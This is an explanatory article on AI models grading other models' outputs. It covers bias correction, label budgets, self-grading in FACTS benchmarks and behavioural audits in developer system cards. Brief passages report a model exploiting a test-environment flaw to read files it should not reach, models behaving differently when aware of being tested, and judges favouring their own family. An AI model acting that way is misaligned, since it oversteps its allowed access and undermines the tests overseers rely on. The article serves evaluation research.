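cut-off = 17% − 1.645 × standard error

If the judge's rates are estimated from 200 labelled replies, 20 of them wrong, and the judge then grades 2,000 more, the cut-off is 13.1%. A chatbot would need a true failure rate of about 4.5% to have an even chance of approval. If the shop knew the judge's rates exactly, a true failure rate of 8% would be enough. Most of the margin therefore comes from uncertainty about the judge's rates, and grading more replies with the same judge would hardly reduce it.

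In this case the shop would do better without the judge. With a test based on 200 human labels alone, a chatbot with a failure rate of 6.5% has an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps, which is harder to meet when failures are rare. In their experiments, the method beat human labels alone when the judge was good, although prediction-powered inference usually did even better. Their guarantee is approximate and becomes less reliable when the labelled sample contains very few failures. It also requires testers to choose the judge using separate data, because picking the one that looks best on the labelled sample makes false approvals more likely.

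### When the data cannot reveal a bias

Some testers try to remove a judge's bias without human labels. They collect many pairwise verdicts, include a feature such as length in a statistical model, and subtract that feature's estimated effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the verdicts alone cannot justify this correction.

In the usual model, the chance that a reply wins depends on its apparent quality:

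apparent quality = true quality + bias × length

Suppose a long reply has an apparent quality of 3 and a short one has 1. The long reply may be better by two points, or the replies may be equally good and the judge may add two points for length. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so more comparisons can't show which is right. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, the data fitted every possible size of bias equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

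The software still reports a figure for the bias because it assumes that length and quality are unrelated. The correction helps if that is roughly true. If better replies tend to be longer, it removes real differences in quality from the scores. In these experiments, it began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality reached somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60.

The same argument applies to self-preference, because coming from the judge's own model family is a fixed feature of a reply, like its length. Position bias differs because the tester can show the same pair of replies in both orders.

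Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to get trusted labels for at least ten items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. In 6,000 trial decisions, this check never allowed a harmful correction, though the data can't rule out a failure rate as high as 6%. The second is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long version. If the longer version adds nothing of value, any difference in how the judge treats the two must come from length.

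They also tested 15 judges on sets of 30 answers whose quality was unrelated to length. With the correction, Llama 3.1 8B found 82% of the five best answers, up from 50%, and four other cheap judges improved by at least 20 points. The strongest judges gained nothing, because they had little length bias to remove.

### How many outputs to label

The number of labels needed depends mainly on the margin of error the tester can accept. The table assumes the tester uses PPI++ with unlimited grades from the shop's judge, which passes 90% of correct replies and 20% of wrong ones.

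| 95% margin of error | 70% accurate model, people only | With the judge | 90% accurate model, people only | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 320 | 170 | 140 | 95 |
| ±3 points | 900 | 470 | 380 | 260 |
| ±2 points | 2,020 | 1,050 | 860 | 590 |
| ±1 point | 8,070 | 4,190 | 3,460 | 2,380 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. To compare two models, the tester needs a full set of labels for each. If the models answer different questions, the margin on the difference between their scores is about 1.4 times the margin on a single score. Labelling both models' replies to the same questions usually makes the margin on the difference smaller.

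A published label count can mislead when applied to a different case. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge there passes 30% of wrong answers and 30% of all outputs, which implies that almost none of the outputs are correct. For a model with 70% accuracy, the same judge and number of labels would give an interval about 16 points wide. It is better to label 50 to 100 outputs first, measure how often the judge disagrees with people, and use that to calculate how many more labels are needed.

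Estimating the judge's two rates also requires enough wrong replies, as does the test for self-preference. If the sample contains only 20 wrong replies and the judge passes four of them, its true pass rate on wrong replies could plausibly be from 6% to 44%.

Choosing the sample carefully can save labels in some cases. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores track human ones. It draws 20 random samples and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with several other models is closest to its agreement on the full set. People then label only that sample. This needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy, which matters when an expert such as an oncologist can cost $500 an hour. But the method doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, so a tester who wants the confidence intervals above should use a random sample.

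### When the labellers disagree

Most of these methods treat the human grade as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that graders agree or that a rule set in advance settles their disagreements. As when checking reference answers, two people should grade at least part of the sample independently, and a third can settle factual disputes.

Random labelling errors do less harm than a bias the labellers share. Dorner and colleagues simulated a grader that used the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But if all the labellers prefer confident replies, the correction builds that preference into every score. Poorly instructed labellers are in effect another biased judge, and the factor-of-two limit applies to them too.

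If labellers disagree because the policy is unclear, the shop should clarify it and regrade the affected replies for every model. Other disagreements are differences of opinion, such as whether an apology is warm enough. For these, the tester can record the share of labellers who passed the reply, such as two out of three, because prediction-powered inference works with any numerical grade. The correction from two rates can't use such grades directly because it requires every reply to be either right or wrong.

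Dropping the disputed replies would leave an easier sample, so it is better to calculate the score twice, first counting every disputed reply as correct and then counting them all as wrong. If 12 of the shop's 200 labelled replies are in dispute, the two scores from basic prediction-powered inference will be six points apart. A stated margin of ±5.4 points doesn't include that difference, so the shop should report both scores.

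## Checking a published evaluation for self-grading

People who run a test can measure how far their judge distorts the score. Someone who reads the score in a paper or a launch announcement has to work from whatever the publisher disclosed. Six questions cover most of it:

1. **Who wrote the questions?** If the tested model or a relative did, expect a small advantage from familiar topics and wording.
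2. **Who wrote the reference answers?** This usually matters most. If people only approved a model's drafts, look for how many drafts they changed.
3. **Who filtered the items?** A rule that depends on a tested model's answers can push its score up or down.
4. **Which model graded?** Look for the exact version, and whether it had a reference answer or source document.
5. **Did people check a sample of the grades?** The most useful figure is how often the judge passed wrong replies, preferably for each tested model.
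6. **Does the result hold under another judge?** Look for each judge's scores separately, because an average can hide a disagreement.

If the publisher doesn't answer a question, the reader should treat the answer as unknown. Even if an answer reveals a problem, the result may still hold. For example, if a judge favours its own model by three points, that bias accounts for only three points of a twenty-point lead.

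### A test with fixed answers

Google's FACTS Leaderboard averages four tests of whether models get facts right. One of them, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 short questions, such as the boiling point of triphosgene, which models must answer from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe how they made it:

- They collected questions that many users were interested in and used language models to remove unsuitable ones.
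- Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers with a search tool. The researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the draft.
- Five open-weight models tried the questions without search, and the researchers kept only those that all five failed.
- Three people checked each remaining answer against the web. They could correct a faulty item or discard it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every reply three times against the stored answer.

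Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the 15 tested models. It came second with 63.2%, behind Gemini 3 Pro with 76.4%. The same model therefore drafted the reference answers, graded the replies and took the test. This is probably less of a problem than it looks, because Gemini drafted the answers from search results that it doesn't get during the test, and people checked every draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat GPT-5 by 7.4 points. Wrong reference answers alone could explain that lead only if they made up more than 7% of the answer key and Gemini repeated nearly all of them.

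The filter is more worrying because it counted an open-weight model as failing whenever its answer differed from Gemini's draft. Questions with wrong drafts were therefore especially likely to survive, as in Humanity's Last Exam. Human annotators then had to catch the wrong drafts, but they saw each draft before they judged it. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many drafts the annotators corrected or rejected.

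They also tried grading with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, which gave one grade each. They report that the ranking stayed the same but don't give the scores. Gemini still supplied a third of the panel's grades, so a panel without it would have been a stronger check.

In FACTS Search, where models can search the web, Google's involvement may have lowered a Google model's score. People wrote 328 of the 1,884 questions, and software or Gemini generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. Three people had to approve every item. The researchers then removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. That model came last of the 15, with 60.0%, and the filter may be part of the reason. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the grading, and the paper reports no human check of its grades. In another of the paper's four tests, which uses images, people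 wrote the rubrics, but the paper doesn't name the model that applies them.

### The same replies under three companies' judges

FACTS Grounding tests whether a long reply sticks to a document supplied with the question. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people write all 1,719 prompts and then checked each one by hand. The benchmark has no reference answers. The judge compares the reply with the document and marks the reply inaccurate if any claim in it is unsupported.

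Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all graded the same replies and were also among the models being tested. The table gives each judge's final scores for the five best models, averaged over the public and private halves of the test, with their ranks among all nine models.

| Tested model | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.9% (1st) | 77.3% (2nd) | 85.6% (1st) |
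| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7% (2nd) | 78.6% (1st) | 82.5% (3rd) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0% (3rd) | 72.0% (4th) | 81.1% (4th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% (5th) | 69.8% (5th) | 83.9% (2nd) |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% (4th) | 72.8% (3rd) | 77.7% (5th) |

Each judge ranked itself higher than the other two judges did. Some judges are stricter than others, so it is fairer to compare each score with that judge's average for all nine models. On that basis, Claude scored itself about 4.5 points higher than the others scored it, and GPT-4o scored itself about 3.6 points higher. Gemini did not score itself higher, and it ranked one place lower under each of the other judges only because that judge ranked itself above Gemini. Jacovi and colleagues put the average increase from self-grading at 3.23%.

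The judges differ much more in strictness. Across the nine models, Gemini gave an average score of 82% and GPT-4o gave 66%, so a score on this test means little unless the reader knows which model graded it. But the main result, that Google's models did best, doesn't depend on using Google's judge, because a Google model also came first when either GPT-4o or Claude was the judge.

The researchers also compared the judges with human labels on about 400 replies. Gemini passed 56% of the replies people had marked as unsupported, Claude passed 45% and GPT-4o passed 32%. Even where all three judges agree on a ranking, they miss many errors.

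The second version, from December 2025, is harder to check. It uses the same prompts, but the judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which were also tested and came second and third. Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, have models in the test but no judge. Cheng and colleagues publish only the average of the two judges' scores, so readers can't repeat the comparison above. If each judge still gave itself about four extra points, averaging would cut the bonus to about two points. That wouldn't explain GPT-5's lead of 7.5 points over Claude Opus 4.5, but it could easily explain its lead of 0.6 over Gemini 3 Pro.

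The new judges also still pass many unsupported replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 unsupported replies in a human-labelled sample, and GPT-5 passed 22. These counts are inferred from the published accuracy figures.

The software company Tessl found a similar pattern with newer models when it graded one of its own benchmarks with three judges. Claude Sonnet was the most generous and GPT-5.5 the strictest, with an average gap of 6.9 points between them. Only the top of the ranking was stable, and one model's score on a single skill moved by 47 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus gave itself 4.6 points more than the other judges gave it, though differences in strictness could explain some of that difference.

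### A laboratory's models testing one another

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model plays the users and tools in a simulated situation and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen qualities, such as deception and willingness to help with fraud.

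Anthropic discloses that Claude Mythos 5 and a variant trained only to be helpful acted as the investigators in the audit, running about 4,100 sessions for each tested model. The audit draws on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Mythos 5 was also the judge and one of the models compared. The new model did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

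Mythos 5 scored itself below its successor, so simple favouritism towards itself can't explain that part of the ranking. All the models in the audit are versions of Claude, so if the judge is lenient towards Claude in general, they will all look safer than they are, but the order may still be right. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and recommends using them mainly to compare models. A shared blind spot is a more serious risk. If Mythos 5 doesn't recognise some kind of misleading answer as misleading, it could miss such answers from every model, and as investigator it may never test for them.

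To test for one kind of bias, Anthropic had Claude models grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling them either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told the transcript was Claude's. Anthropic calls it the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, which suggests that Mythos 5, the audit's actual judge, showed no clear bias. But the test measures only the effect of the label, not whether a judge favours a familiar style.

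The company also asked Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment chapter with internal discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate but listed some omissions, and Anthropic published the review. The review is useful for checking whether the company left things out, but it is a poor check on the audit scores because Mythos 5 had awarded them. The human work is better evidence. Staff reviewed hundreds of transcripts, and an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 exploiting a flaw in a test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach.

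The account of the audit doesn't say how often the judge agreed with human reviewers, or whether another company's judge would rank the models in the same order. (For AA-Omniscience, a separate test of factual knowledge, the card gives scores without naming the grader.)

Anthropic has used judges from several companies before. It released Petri, a public toolkit for audits of this type, in October 2025 and later handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. *Petri*, a summary of how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 investigated 362 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 then scored every transcript, and the published figures are averages of their scores. If each judge's scores were listed separately, a reader could check for favouritism, as with the first version of FACTS Grounding.

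Changing the judge wouldn't help if the tested model behaves differently because it has noticed the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the later system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, a judge found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card contains little information about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

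### Official and company guidance

The main guidance on these questions, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

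The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network, explicitly excludes how evaluators should build their own tests and how to interpret results. A publisher could therefore follow it and still have a model write the answer key.

Google's advice deals directly with model judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes a method with three parts:

- **Stability.** Have the judge grade the same output several times. If the scores vary a lot, the rubric is probably too vague.
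- **Agreement with people.** Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
- **Several judges.** Give each criterion to a separate evaluator, and have at least two different models grade the same output.

These are a company's recommendations and are not binding. The second is the most valuable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges from nine providers, warns that raw agreement overstates how well a judge can tell good replies from bad. In FACTS Grounding, GPT-4o with one candidate prompt agreed with people on 84% of replies even though it passed 98% of the unsupported ones, because most replies were good. The researchers chose a different prompt, which had only 81% agreement but passed 32% of the unsupported replies.

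Google's third step won't catch mistakes that the judges share. In Lagonsin's account, none of the three steps includes checking who wrote the reference answers, so a judge could pass all three and still grade against incorrect ones.

### A model disclosure statement

A publisher can answer all six questions in one paragraph. This example is for an invented comparison of two shop chatbots, and the models Heron, Plover and Wren are also invented:

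> We tested chatbot A (built on Heron 4.1) and chatbot B (built on Plover 3) on 400 questions about returns, 300 from customers' messages and 100 from a third model, Wren 2. Two members of the returns staff wrote every reference answer from the current policy before either chatbot ran. They also dropped 12 other questions that the policy didn't settle, without seeing any model's answers. Wren 2 graded the replies against the reference answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and gave A 89% and B 80%. Staff also graded a random 200 replies from each chatbot without seeing Wren's grades. They found that Wren had passed 2 of A's 20 wrong replies and 4 of B's 40, and had failed 3 correct replies from each. When Plover 3 graded all the replies instead, A scored 90% and B 82%. We don't know whether any of the three models learned from another's outputs, and we haven't tested questions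 in languages other than English.
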